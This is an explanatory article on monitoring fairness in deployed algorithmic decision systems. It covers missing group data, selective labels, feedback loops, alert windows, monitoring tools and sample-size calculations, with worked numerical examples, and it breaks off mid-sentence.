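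A gap between groups can grow across the stages of a decision even if each stage looks acceptable on its own. Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, a ratio of 0.83. Recruiters then interview 50% of the recommended applicants from group A and 45% of those from group B, a ratio of 0.90. Both ratios are above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But 30% of all group A applicants reach an interview, compared with 22.5% of group B's, a ratio of 0.75.

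People who act on a model's predictions can also narrow the disparities those predictions would produce. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about suspected child neglect see a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts the risk that a child will later enter foster care. The workers decide whether to "screen in" the case for investigation. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed workers. The disparity in screen-in rates between Black and white children was 9%, but would have been 20% if the county had followed the tool alone. The workers said they looked at a family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

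Monitoring only the tool's scores would have overstated the disparity that families experienced, but the workers' decisions alone would not have shown how much the result depended on workers overruling the tool. If the county later hired less experienced staff or pressed them to follow the score, the gap could widen with no change to the model. The 20% figure is hypothetical, since the tool never made the decisions alone. A smaller disparity in investigations also does not show that the workers chose the right cases.

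Studies of hiring have found mixed effects from algorithmic recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following an algorithm's recommendations led employers to better or less traditional candidates. They also cite *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024), a study of a large company that found human judgments informed by algorithmic recommendations were more discriminatory than human judgments alone. Recruiters also vary in how much they rely on the ranking. When there are fewer applications to read, applicants in the bottom half of a ranking can still make the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time, according to research by Fabris and colleagues (2026) that the hiring study also cites.

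Harver's platform sorts applicants into "do not recommend", "recommend" and "highly recommend", and clients can change the score bands. The 2025 audit tested only the default threshold for "recommend". An employer that interviews only people in the top band would need to compute its selection rates at that band, because two groups can pass the lower threshold equally often and still differ in how often they reach the higher one.

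## Missing group data, missing outcomes and feedback

To compare selection rates by race or sex, an operator needs a record of each person's race or sex. To calculate most other fairness metrics, the operator also needs the true outcome. Developers can choose a test set that contains both, but the operator of a live system often has neither. The system's decisions determine which outcomes the operator can observe, and sometimes change people's later prospects.

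### Why group membership is often unrecorded

US lenders must show that they do not discriminate by race when they offer credit cards and car loans, yet they generally may not require applicants to state their race. Mortgage lenders do ask, but applicants can decline to answer. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) adds that health plans lack race and ethnicity data on most of their members, because collecting it is expensive and some people fear discrimination if they answer.

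One remedy is to ask people to report their group voluntarily. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) says that US lenders may invite applicants to do this if they use the answers only to check compliance. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose an office flags 200 of 1,000 applicants from group B and asks about ethnicity after announcing its decisions. If 80% of the unflagged applicants answer but only 50% of the flagged ones do, the office will have records for 640 unflagged and 100 flagged members of the group, and their selection rate will appear to be 13.5% instead of 20%. Asking before the decision reduces this problem, but many people may still not answer, as in the hiring study.

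Another option is to use a trusted third party that already holds the group data, such as a statistics office. The operator sends it coded identifiers and decisions. The third party matches these to its records and returns only the totals for each group. Amsterdam's officials did something similar when they ran Lighthouse Reports' tests. The operator never handles anyone's ethnicity, but it depends on the third party for every new measurement. The third party may have to withhold totals for very small groups, because those totals could identify individuals.

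European Union data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex, age or nationality. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

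That text covers providers, who develop a system, but not deployers, who use it and are often better placed to monitor it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. EU legislators took up the proposal in 2026, so a deployer should check the text in force before relying on the exception.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

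When nobody has recorded race, US analysts often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two sets of census figures. Suppose an applicant has a surname that 60% of the time belongs to someone in group A and 40% of the time to someone in group B. The applicant's area is home to 0.1% of all the members of group A in the country and 0.3% of all the members of group B. The analyst multiplies the two figures for each group:

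Group A: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

Group B: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

Dividing each result by the sum of the two, 0.18, gives a 33% chance that the applicant belongs to group A and a 67% chance for group B. The calculation assumes that, within each group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live.

The analyst can then assign each person to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a threshold, often 50%, and leave everyone else out. Alternatively, the analyst can count each person partly in each group, so an applicant with a 33% probability of being in group A and a 67% probability of being in group B counts as 0.33 of a person in A and 0.67 in B.

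The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case about car loans that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. The case was controversial, partly because studies had found that BISG tended to overstate disparities.

### How assigning people to their likeliest group biases the gap

Chen and colleagues explain the overstatement with a hypothetical bank that serves two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. In the high-income neighbourhood, 70 people belong to group A and 30 to group B. In the low-income neighbourhood, the numbers are reversed. The bank approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the low-income one. It therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

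An analyst who knows only the addresses would assign everyone in the high-income neighbourhood to group A and everyone in the low-income one to group B. The measured approval rates would be 100% for group A and 0% for group B, a gap of 100 percentage points. The mistakes don't cancel out, because everyone wrongly assigned to group A got a loan and no one wrongly assigned to group B did.

Weighting people by their probabilities gives the correct answer here, but not if the bank treats neighbours differently depending on their group. The table compares both methods in this example, a second from Chen and colleagues, and a third that reverses the second.

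| Approval policy within each neighbourhood | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both groups | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Group B's rate 10 points higher (80% v 70%; 30% v 20%) | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Group A's rate 10 points higher (80% v 70%; 30% v 20%) | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

The last row is the most worrying for monitoring because weighting understates the gap when the bank treats members of group B worse than their neighbours, which is the kind of discrimination an audit should find.

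Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 with self-reported race. The data did not include surnames, so they estimated race from location alone. Assigning people to groups overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and left out 63% of applicants, up from 6.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that the error was smaller at 50% because two biases happened to offset each other, which may not happen in other data. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), a review of Meta's housing advertisements, similarly found in synthetic data that disparities measured with BISG depended on the threshold.

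Weighting is accurate when people with the same proxy information have the same chance of approval, whatever their group. This is true if a model alone makes the decision and the proxy information includes all its inputs. But the analyst would then need to know each group's share of the people with each combination of inputs, which census tables rarely provide.

### What bounds remain possible

An analyst can report every gap that is consistent with the data instead of a single estimate. Kallus and colleagues consider an analyst with two datasets, one with decisions and proxy information but no groups, and another with groups and proxy information but no decisions. Unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the decision, even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine the gap without further assumptions.

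The data do limit how large the gap can be. If a share r of a neighbourhood belongs to group A and the bank approves a share s of its residents, the share who both belong to group A and got approval must lie between

max(0, r + s − 1) and min(r, s)

In the second row of the table, the bank approves 73 people in the high-income neighbourhood. Only 30 residents there belong to group B, so between 43 and 70 of the approvals went to group A. The bank approves 27 people in the low-income neighbourhood, any number of whom could belong to group A. In total, group A received between 43 and 97 of the 100 approvals, and group B received the rest. Each group has 100 members, so the gap could be anything from 14 points in group B's favour to 94 points in group A's, and the analyst cannot tell which group had the higher approval rate.

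A proxy that predicts group more accurately narrows the range. If each neighbourhood were 95% one group and the approval numbers stayed the same, the gap would be between 36 and 56 points in group A's favour. A proxy that predicts the decision also narrows the range. In the first row of the table, the neighbourhood determines the decision, so the upper and lower bounds are both 40 points.

Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and included zero. As in the study by Chen and colleagues, surnames were missing, so this was not a full test of BISG.

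The bounds were more informative for an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, using data on 4,891 patients. Genetic variants that affect the right dose are strongly correlated with race. With these variants as proxies, the bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm identified a smaller share of Asian patients than of other patients. The comparison between Black and white patients remained unclear even with these proxies. Bounds can therefore confirm some gaps without data on each person's group, but an operator with weak proxies may learn only that it needs better data.

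### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. The benefits office learns whether an application was fraudulent only if someone investigates it, usually because the system flagged it. Employers never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, meaning that true outcomes are known only for people who received a particular decision.

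Selective labels limit which metrics the benefits office can compute if it investigates only flagged applications.

| Metric | Can the office compute it? |
|---|---|
| Selection rate | Yes, on the day of the decision |
| Positive predictive value and false discovery rate | Yes, once investigations finish |
| False positive share (Amsterdam's metric) | Yes, once investigations finish |
| Calibration | Only for scores above the threshold |
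| False positive rate | Only approximately, if missed fraud is rare |
| True positive rate | No, because missed fraud is unknown |

If a bank counts approval as the positive decision, the positive predictive value is the share of approved applicants who repay. The bank can compute this too, but not the share of creditworthy applicants it approved, which equal opportunity requires.

Error rates calculated from the available outcomes can also be misleading while other cases are still pending. Suppose the office flags 100 applications from each group, and half of the flags in each group are wrong. It has finished all of group A's investigations. In group B it has cleared 45 of the 50 honest applicants but confirmed only 20 of the 50 frauds, because fraud takes longer to confirm. The false discovery rate is 50% for group A but appears to be 69% for group B (45 out of 65). The office can reduce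 this error by waiting until nearly all the cases flagged in a given month have closed in both groups, but it will then take longer to detect any real gap.

### Checking a random sample of unflagged cases

The office can estimate how much fraud it misses by investigating some unflagged applications at random. Suppose it has flagged 1,200 applications, of which 700 were fraudulent and 500 were honest, and left 10,000 unflagged. It checks 500 of the unflagged ones and finds 15 frauds, or 3%. This suggests that it missed about 300 frauds in total:

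15 / 500 × 10,000 = 300

The true positive rate is then 700 / (700 + 300), or 70%. This estimate is uncertain because the sample contains only 15 frauds. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed frauds runs from about 180 to 490, which puts the true positive rate between 59% and 79%. Over the same range, the false positive rate stays between 4.8% and 5.0% because honest applications greatly outnumber missed frauds.

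Splitting the sample by group makes the estimates less certain. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Applications checked | 400 | 100 |
| Frauds found in the sample | 10 | 5 |
| Estimated missed frauds | 200 (110 to 360) | 100 (40 to 220) |
| Frauds caught by flags | 500 | 200 |
| True positive rate | 71% (58% to 82%) | 67% (47% to 82%) |

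The estimated gap is about five points, but the sample is too small to show which group has the higher rate. If the fraud rates stayed the same, checking 250 applications from each group would narrow group B's interval to roughly 54% to 78% but widen group A's to 54% to 84%. The office would also have to weight the groups by their true sizes to calculate an overall figure.

It could instead check more applications with scores just below the threshold, where missed fraud is probably more common. Each checked application then has to count as the number of applications it represents, so one with a 1 in 5 chance of selection counts as five, and one with a 1 in 50 chance counts as fifty.

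Random checks burden honest people, who made up 485 of the 500 in this sample. A review of existing files would be less intrusive than a home visit, though it might miss more fraud. Investigators also have to apply the same standard to flagged and unflagged files, and Amsterdam's experience shows how subjective that judgment can be. A bank doing the equivalent audit would have to lend to some people it would normally refuse. In other settings, random decisions may be unacceptable. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of deciding bail by tossing a coin.

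### How decisions shape the data that follow

Selective labels become more harmful when developers use them to update the system. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers record the crimes they find, and those records influence where the software sends them next.

Ensign and colleagues model this with an urn of red and black balls, which stand for past crimes in areas A and B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. An area with more balls therefore gets more visits, which lead to more recorded crimes.

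If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits to each settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the software never detects that the rates are equal. If the rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the area with more crime eventually approaches 100%.

Visits can take a very long time to concentrate in one area. Starting with 50 balls of each colour, and ignoring random variation, it would take more than a trillion recorded crimes for the 11% area to receive 90% of visits. The result for nearly equal rates is therefore more useful as evidence that the method is flawed than as a forecast of what a police force would see.

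The loop was much faster in a simulation based on two areas of Oakland, California, in which estimated drug crime rates were further apart and older records were gradually discarded. One area should have received about 57% of visits, but its share moved towards 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on patrols, reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the records from areas that police visit often. Suppose officers make 90 visits to area A and 10 to area B, and find a crime on 10% of visits to each. They record nine crimes in A and one in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves an average of 0.9 in each, which correctly shows equal rates. Weighting the records, as in the fraud audit, has the same purpose. In simulations, the corrected system sent police to each area roughly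 in proportion to its crime. But the method assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise.

### When a fairness constraint harms the group it protects

Decisions can also change people's circumstances. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose loans affect borrowers' credit scores. A score rises when the borrower repays and falls after a default, while people who don't get a loan keep the same score.

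Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and earns the bank £1,000, while a default lowers the score by 100 points and costs the bank £4,000. The table shows what this means for 100 members of a protected group.

| Chance of repaying | People | Expected score change per loan | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +35 | +£500 |
| 70% | 10 | +5 | −£500 |
| 50% | 70 | −25 | −£1,500 |

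In the other group, 70 of every 100 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 30 have a 50% chance. A bank that only wants profit lends to the people with a 90% chance, who make up 20% of the protected group and 70% of the other group. Now suppose the bank must satisfy a fairness constraint and chooses the most profitable way to do so.

| Policy | Loans per 100 people in the protected group | Group's average score change |
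|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 20 | +7.0 |
| Equal selection rates, protected group is 40% of applicants | 30 | +7.5 |
| Equal selection rates, protected group is 10% of applicants | 70 | −2.5 |
| Equal true positive rates, protected group is 10% of applicants | 77 | −4.2 |

When the protected group is large, risky loans to its members are costly, so the bank equalizes selection rates mainly by lending less to the other group. When the protected group is small, the bank keeps its profitable loans to the other group and makes many loans to protected applicants who are likely to default. A monitor that tracks selection rates would show no gap in either case, even though the protected group's average score rises in the first and falls in the second.

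Liu and colleagues prove that requiring either equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Neither constraint is always better. A bank under neither constraint does not lower the average in their model, because they assume that any loan profitable for the bank also benefits the borrower on average. That assumption would not hold for a lender that profits from loans its borrowers can't afford. The constraints are more likely to help if the bank underestimates the protected group's ability to repay. The model covers only one round of decisions. It also treats a refusal as harmless, which may understate the harm of being turned down for a mortgage or a business loan.

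Valdrighi and colleagues find that a fairer policy can turn out better for the lender than it looked before deployment. This can happen when loans improve disadvantaged applicants' prospects enough that they cost the lender less when they return. But if the lender measures its losses by prediction errors, its results can also improve because applicants have become less creditworthy. Defaults may push borderline applicants' scores so low that refusing them is easy and usually correct. Someone monitoring only error rates could mistake this for progress.

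### What monitors of dynamic fairness estimate

To detect effects like these, a monitor has to track how the groups are doing as well as how the system treats them. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, built monitors that estimate the current difference between two groups' average well-being. In their lending example, this is the difference in average credit score:

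gap at time t = E(X | A, history) − E(X | B, history)

Here X is the credit score of a randomly chosen member of the group, and the history is every earlier application, decision and repayment. After each new application, the monitor updates its confidence interval for this gap.

A simple average of all the scores so far would be out of date, because each loan changes the group's average. Henzinger and colleagues assume that the size of each change is known. For example, if one member of a group of ten repays and gains one point, the group's average rises by 0.1. The monitor subtracts all earlier changes from each observed score, averages the results to estimate the group's starting average, then adds the changes back to get the current average.

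Suppose the first three applicants from this group have scores of 6, 5 and 7, and the first two repay before the third applies. The corrected scores are 6, 4.9 and 6.8, which average 5.9. Adding back the total change of 0.2 gives a current estimate of 6.1.

The method needs a lot of data to give a narrow interval. With scores from 0 to 10, its formula requires about 880 observations per group to estimate the gap to within two points at 95% confidence. Estimating it to within half a point takes about 14,000 observations per group.

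In simulated lending, the monitor's estimates matched the true gap, and each update took about three microseconds. The simulation also illustrated the problem that Liu and colleagues describe, because a profit-maximising policy led to a fairer distribution of credit scores in the long run than a policy that equalised true positive rates.

The method's assumptions would be harder to meet in a real deployment. Before the next application arrives, the monitor must know the current applicant's group and score and whether they repaid. It also needs the correct size of every change in score. If a repayment adds half a point but the monitor assumes one, the error can grow as loans accumulate, and the interval does not allow for it. An operator could check for this by periodically measuring the credit scores of a random sample from each group, including people who never applied for a loan.

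## How a monitoring system turns logged decisions into alerts

Whatever metric an operator chooses, a monitor can calculate it only from the records the system keeps. Suppose the benefits office's system scores an application on 2 March and an investigator closes the case on 14 May. To use that case in every metric discussed so far, the office needs a record like this one:

| Field | Example | What the monitor uses it for |
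|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | 48213 | Attaching the outcome later |
| Time of decision | 2 March, 10:14 | Assigning the case to a window |
| Inputs | Income, household size and so on | Detecting changes in the applicants, or rerunning the case through another model |
| Score | 0.71 | Checking calibration and cases near the threshold |
| Threshold | 0.65 | Telling a new threshold from a change in scores |
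| Model version | 3.2 | Telling an update from a change in applicants |
| Final decision | Investigated | Measuring the gap after staff have acted on the flag |
| Group | B | Comparing groups |
| Outcome | Honest, 14 May | Calculating error rates |

The office may never learn the last two. It controls the others but has to save them at the time of the decision. If the office stores only the current threshold and lowers it in June, it can no longer tell which of March's applicants the system flagged.

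### Joining outcomes to decisions

The outcome usually comes from a different system, weeks or months after the score. Amazon SageMaker, a service from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS for building and running models, uses an identifier to match each outcome to its score. According to AWS's *Ingest Ground Truth labels and merge them with predictions*, SageMaker generates an identifier for each prediction but uses the customer's own instead if there is one. An office can base its identifiers on the case numbers its investigators already use.

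Matching can fail without an error message. If one branch changes the format of its case numbers, its outcomes no longer match the logged decisions, and the branch disappears from the error rates. The gap between groups may then move simply because that branch served more people from one group. The office should track the share of cases with a matched outcome in each group.

SageMaker files each outcome under the date when someone established it, which may differ from the prediction date. The office has to choose which date determines the window. If it uses the closing date, May's figures will mix applications from several months, perhaps scored by different versions of the model. Using the decision date keeps the versions apart, but March's error rates will keep changing until all of March's cases close.

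### From counts to an alert

Suppose a window contains 400 applications from each group, and the system flagged 96 from group A and 124 from group B. The gap in selection rates and its 95% confidence interval are

Gap = 31% − 24% = 7 points

Standard error = √(0.24 × 0.76 / 400 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 400) = 3.1 points

Interval = 7 ± 1.96 × 3.1 = 0.8 to 13.2 points

Whether the office gets an alert depends on how it uses these numbers. If its limit is five points, three common rules give different results:

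| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Alert if the estimated gap is above 5 points | Alert |
| Alert if the whole interval is above zero | Alert |
| Alert if the whole interval is above 5 points | No alert |

Comparing only the estimate with the limit ignores chance, so small windows produce many false alerts. Requiring the interval to exclude zero accounts for chance but not for the size of the gap, so with 40,000 applications per group, the office would get an alert about a gap of one point. Requiring the whole interval to exceed the limit produces the fewest false alerts but takes the longest to raise an alert. If the rates in this example stayed the same, the office would need about 3,800 applications from each group before it got an alert. Under any of these rules, frequent checking makes false alerts more likely unless the office corrects for it.

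Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that reported problems with thresholds or alert quality, including alert fatigue, in which engineers stop reacting because they get too many alerts. They also found that software usually runs the checks and sends the alerts, while people still do most of the work of choosing metrics.

### How the window trades delay against noise

Suppose 100 people from each group apply every week. For the first 11 weeks, the system flags about 20% of each group. From the start of week 12, it flags about 30% of group B. These are the measured gaps in percentage points (group B's selection rate minus group A's):

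Weeks 1–11: +3, −5, +7, −2, −8, +4, +9, −6, +1, −4, +1

Weeks 12–24: +6, +16, +4, +13, +2, +17, +11, +8, +19, +3, +14, +7, +10

The office gets an alert whenever the measured gap exceeds five points in either direction. A fixed window starts over after each period, a sliding window drops the oldest week as it adds a new one, and a cumulative window keeps everything since launch.

| Window | False alerts in weeks 1–11 | First alert after the gap opens | Measured gap at the end of week 24 |
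|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one week | 4 | Week 12 | 10.0 points |
| Fixed, four weeks | 0 | Week 16 | 8.5 points |
| Sliding, four weeks | 0 | Week 14 | 8.5 points |
| Cumulative | 0 | Week 22 | 5.4 points |

The one-week window detects the gap immediately, but by then the office has had four false alerts and may not believe the fifth. The measured gap also falls back below the limit in weeks 14, 16 and 21, although nothing has improved. With groups this small, chance alone pushes the measured gap past five points in about a third of one-week windows and about 7% of four-week windows.

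The sliding window gives an alert two weeks before the fixed four-week window because the office does not have to wait for a period to end. But each sliding window shares three quarters of its data with the one before, so two alerts in a row are weaker evidence than two from separate periods. The cumulative window takes 11 weeks to give an alert and still shows only about half of the true gap at the end. It is better for finding a small gap that has existed since launch.

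An operator can also define a window by the number of cases. This keeps noise roughly constant, but small groups fill a window slowly. If only 10 people from group B applied each week, a window of 400 applications from that group would take 40 weeks to fill.

### Scheduled checks in SageMaker Clarify

SageMaker's fairness tool, Clarify, recalculates its metrics on a schedule. In an example from AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, Clarify runs every two days on the predictions from those two days. It calculates DPPL, AWS's name for the difference between two groups' selection rates, and compares it with a range the customer allows, such as −0.1 to 0.1.

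A two-day window may contain few records, so Clarify also calculates a bootstrap confidence interval. It repeatedly draws a random sample from the window's records, with replacement, and recalculates the metric each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the original figure is. Clarify raises an alert only if the interval and the allowed range do not overlap.

Suppose the benefits office received 50 applications from each group in two days, and its system flagged 10 from group A and 20 from group B. The gap is 20 points, twice the limit, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 38 points and overlaps the allowed range, so there is no alert. The overlap shows only that the window is too small to rule out an acceptable gap. AWS interprets an overlap as meaning that the true value is probably within the range, but that conclusion is too strong, because most of this interval is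 outside the range. At the same rates, a one-week window with 175 applications per group would have produced an alert.

AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Clarify availability change*. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. AWS has also closed Model Monitor, the SageMaker service that schedules these checks, to new customers.

AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source software as a replacement. Customers can choose any groups and metrics. They calculate selection rates and error rates for each group and compare them with a baseline from training. They have to set their own limits on the gaps, because the software's default limits cover only overall performance, such as an accuracy of 0.80. The instructions describe an alert whenever a gap crosses the limit and don't mention a confidence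 interval, so a customer who followed them literally would probably get more false alerts from small windows than with Clarify.

### Writing the metric as a conditional probability

Clarify processes decisions in batches, whereas a stream-based monitor updates its counts as each event arrives. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues built such monitors in RTLola, a language also used to monitor drones (*Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2025). An RTLola specification lists the incoming data, the quantities to calculate from them, and the conditions, called triggers, that produce a warning.

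Their specification for COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, checks true positive rates. In words, it gives these instructions:

1. When a defendant receives a score, open a record with the person's group and score.
2. If the person reoffends, add this to the record.
3. After 730 days, add anyone who reoffended to their group's totals, and close the record to free memory.
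4. For each group, calculate the share of reoffenders who had scored above 6, which counts as high risk.
5. Give a warning if the highest and lowest of these rates differ by more than 0.1.

To prevent false alerts in the early days, when each group has only a few cases, Baumeister and colleagues smooth the rates. If the system flagged k of the n people counted so far, the smoothed rate is

(k + γκ) / (n + κ)

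This is the same as adding κ imaginary people to each group and counting a share γ of them as flagged. For COMPAS, they set κ to 100 and γ to 0.5. If the system has flagged 8 of the first 10 people in one group and 4 of the first 10 in another, smoothing reduces the gap from 40 percentage points to less than 4. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the smoothed gap is 36 points.

Smoothing can also create a gap when the groups differ in size. Suppose the system flags 30% of both groups, but has scored 1,000 people from group A and only 50 from group B. With the COMPAS settings, the smoothed rates are 32% for group A and 43% for group B, a gap of more than 11 points that would trigger a warning. Setting γ to the overall rate of 30% would avoid the gap. RTLola allows this because γ can change as data arrive.

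Baumeister and colleagues first tested their approach on simulated hiring. One system accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, and the monitor warned constantly after about 85 time steps. Another accepted 50% of each group, and the monitor gave no warnings. The test was favourable because they had set γ to 0.5, exactly the fair system's acceptance rate.

A simulation of university seminar places compared a procedure that chose students at random with one that tried to equalize acceptance rates between men and women. With a limit of 0.1, the random procedure produced 187 times as many warnings as the equalizing one when κ was 80, but only about 6 times as many when κ was 30. The study treats a large contrast between procedures as a sign of well-chosen settings. But a random draw does not favour either sex, so its warnings reflect chance differences, which an operator might prefer to ignore.

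Baumeister and colleagues also replayed the COMPAS records from Broward County in date order. COMPAS predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, so the monitor could not calculate false positive rates for the first two years. Less than a month later, it detected a gap in those rates between Black and white defendants. Baumeister and colleagues argue that a two-year wait matters little for a tool that stays in use for a long time. But their data cover people screened in 2013 and 2014, so the first warning about false positives would have come after the last screening in the data.

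Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool that makes these specifications shorter and plots the results as they change. Users can write a conditional probability directly, over the whole history or a chosen window, with or without smoothing. The COMPAS specification shrinks from 30 lines to 13. A simpler version, which assumes that the true outcome is already part of the incoming data, takes one line. Applied to the benefits office, it would be

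Warn if |P(flag | group A, honest) − P(flag | group B, honest)| > limit

The paper presents its version of this line as a check of equalized odds, but the line compares only false positive rates. An operator who copied it would miss any gap in true positive rates, which equalized odds also covers, so even a one-line specification needs checking against the metric's definition.

### Content moderation and the cost of running a monitor

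FairMon can also read the European Union's database of content moderation decisions, which large online platforms must report under the Digital Services Act. Baumeister and colleagues used FairMon to compare how often the Google Play Store moderated content automatically in different languages in December 2025. For Italian and English, the daily share of automated moderation was consistently above 90%. For German, it often fell below 80% on weekdays but approached 100% at weekends.

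They suggest that there may be too few human moderators who are fluent in some languages. The weekend pattern could also arise if human moderators mostly work on weekdays. The data do not show whether the automated decisions were worse, so it is unclear whether the difference in treatment harms anyone. The result is also harder to check because the paper's appendix prints a COMPAS specification in place of the one for this comparison. A monitoring window should cover whole weeks, because in this example a two-day window would show a large gap on Tuesday and almost none on Sunday.

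Fetching the data took much longer than a single fairness calculation normally takes. Downloading one day's 5.5 million records took 111 minutes. Filtering at the source reduced them to about 380,000, which took eight minutes to download.

The 2025 study compared how fast RTLola and two databases did the calculation on simulated seminar applications. RTLola was faster than both SQLite, a widely used general database, and RisingWave, which is designed for continuous streams. SQLite took more than 100 seconds to check conditional statistical parity for 500 applicants, but the researchers deliberately used a basic setup and reran the query as new events arrived. The speed difference matters for a platform that makes millions of decisions a day, though an office that needs one result a week could use an ordinary database.

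### Comparing scores without outcomes

A monitor that waits two years for outcomes needs something to check in the meantime. In *FairCanary* (2022), Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson proposed a metric called Quantile Demographic Drift, which uses only scores and group membership. It sorts each group's scores from lowest to highest, divides them into the same number of equal-sized bins, and compares the averages in matching bins:

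QDD for bin b = group A's average score in bin b − group B's average score in bin b

The table gives an invented example with four bins. The office's threshold is 0.65, and in both groups only the top quarter scores above it.

| Part of the group | Group A's average score | Group B's average score | QDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second quarter | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
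| Third quarter | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Highest quarter | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

The selection rate is 25% in both groups, so a statistical parity monitor would find no gap. QDD shows that the third quarter of group B is just below the threshold. If everyone in that quarter scored between 0.55 and 0.65, lowering the threshold to 0.55 would double group B's selection rate and leave group A's unchanged. FairCanary also reuses explanations of individual predictions to estimate which features contribute most to a difference between groups.

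Without outcomes, QDD cannot show whether a difference in scores is justified. Group B's higher scores might reflect more fraud, or a model that wrongly treats irregular pay as suspicious. Like the selection rate, QDD also misses concept shift, because the scores stay the same even if more of the flags are wrong. QDD is most useful as an early sign that scores have changed, which the office can investigate while it waits for outcomes.

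### How often monitors include fairness

In the November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, fairness received less attention than properties such as operational performance (including speed and error messages), safety, and drift in features and predictions. Techniques for finding problems in particular subgroups were also less common.

Only four sources described gaps in "responsible AI" monitoring, such as a lack of fairness metrics, as a challenge, while 31 reported difficulty tracing a fault to its cause. Seventeen sources offered some way to address those monitoring gaps, but this category also includes checks for harmful content and monitoring of language models' reasoning, so the number that monitor fairness could be lower. Naveed and colleagues suggest that few sources may describe these gaps as a challenge because people monitor narrowly, rather than because the field has solved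 the problem.

The review counts publications and products, so it cannot show what share of deployed systems have a fairness monitor. Of its 94 sources, 39 are websites for monitoring tools, and many customers of a tool that can calculate a fairness metric may never turn that feature on.

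## How to tell a real gap from chance when checking repeatedly

If the benefits office finds a five-point gap one week, the system may be treating the groups differently, or the gap may be due to chance. How well the office can tell which depends on how many people it has data on and how often it checks.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose the system wrongly flags 10% of honest applicants in group A and 15% in group B. To plan a test for this gap, an analyst sets two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real gap of a given size, usually 80%. The number of people needed from each group is then

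n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 10% and 15%, n is about 680 honest applicants per group. A group that supplies 100 people with known outcomes a week takes about seven weeks to reach that number. If group B's rate were 12.5%, the gap would be half as large, and the office would need about 2,500 people per group, which would take 25 weeks.

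More data on the larger group helps only up to a point. Even if the office knew group A's rate exactly, it would still need about 400 people from group B.

A test on too few people can easily miss a large gap. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, ran a fairness audit on synthetic patient records for 16 diseases. The largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant for any disease. The smallest age group contained about 30 patients who had the disease, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. The audit therefore could not show whether the model treated age groups alike. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing the smallest detectable gap next to every result. Their formula for calculating it is only a rough guide, since some gaps below the calculated minimum still reached significance.

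### The cost of looking every week

A 5% significance level applies to one test. If the office tests each week's new applicants separately for a year and the system is fair throughout, the chance of at least one false alert is

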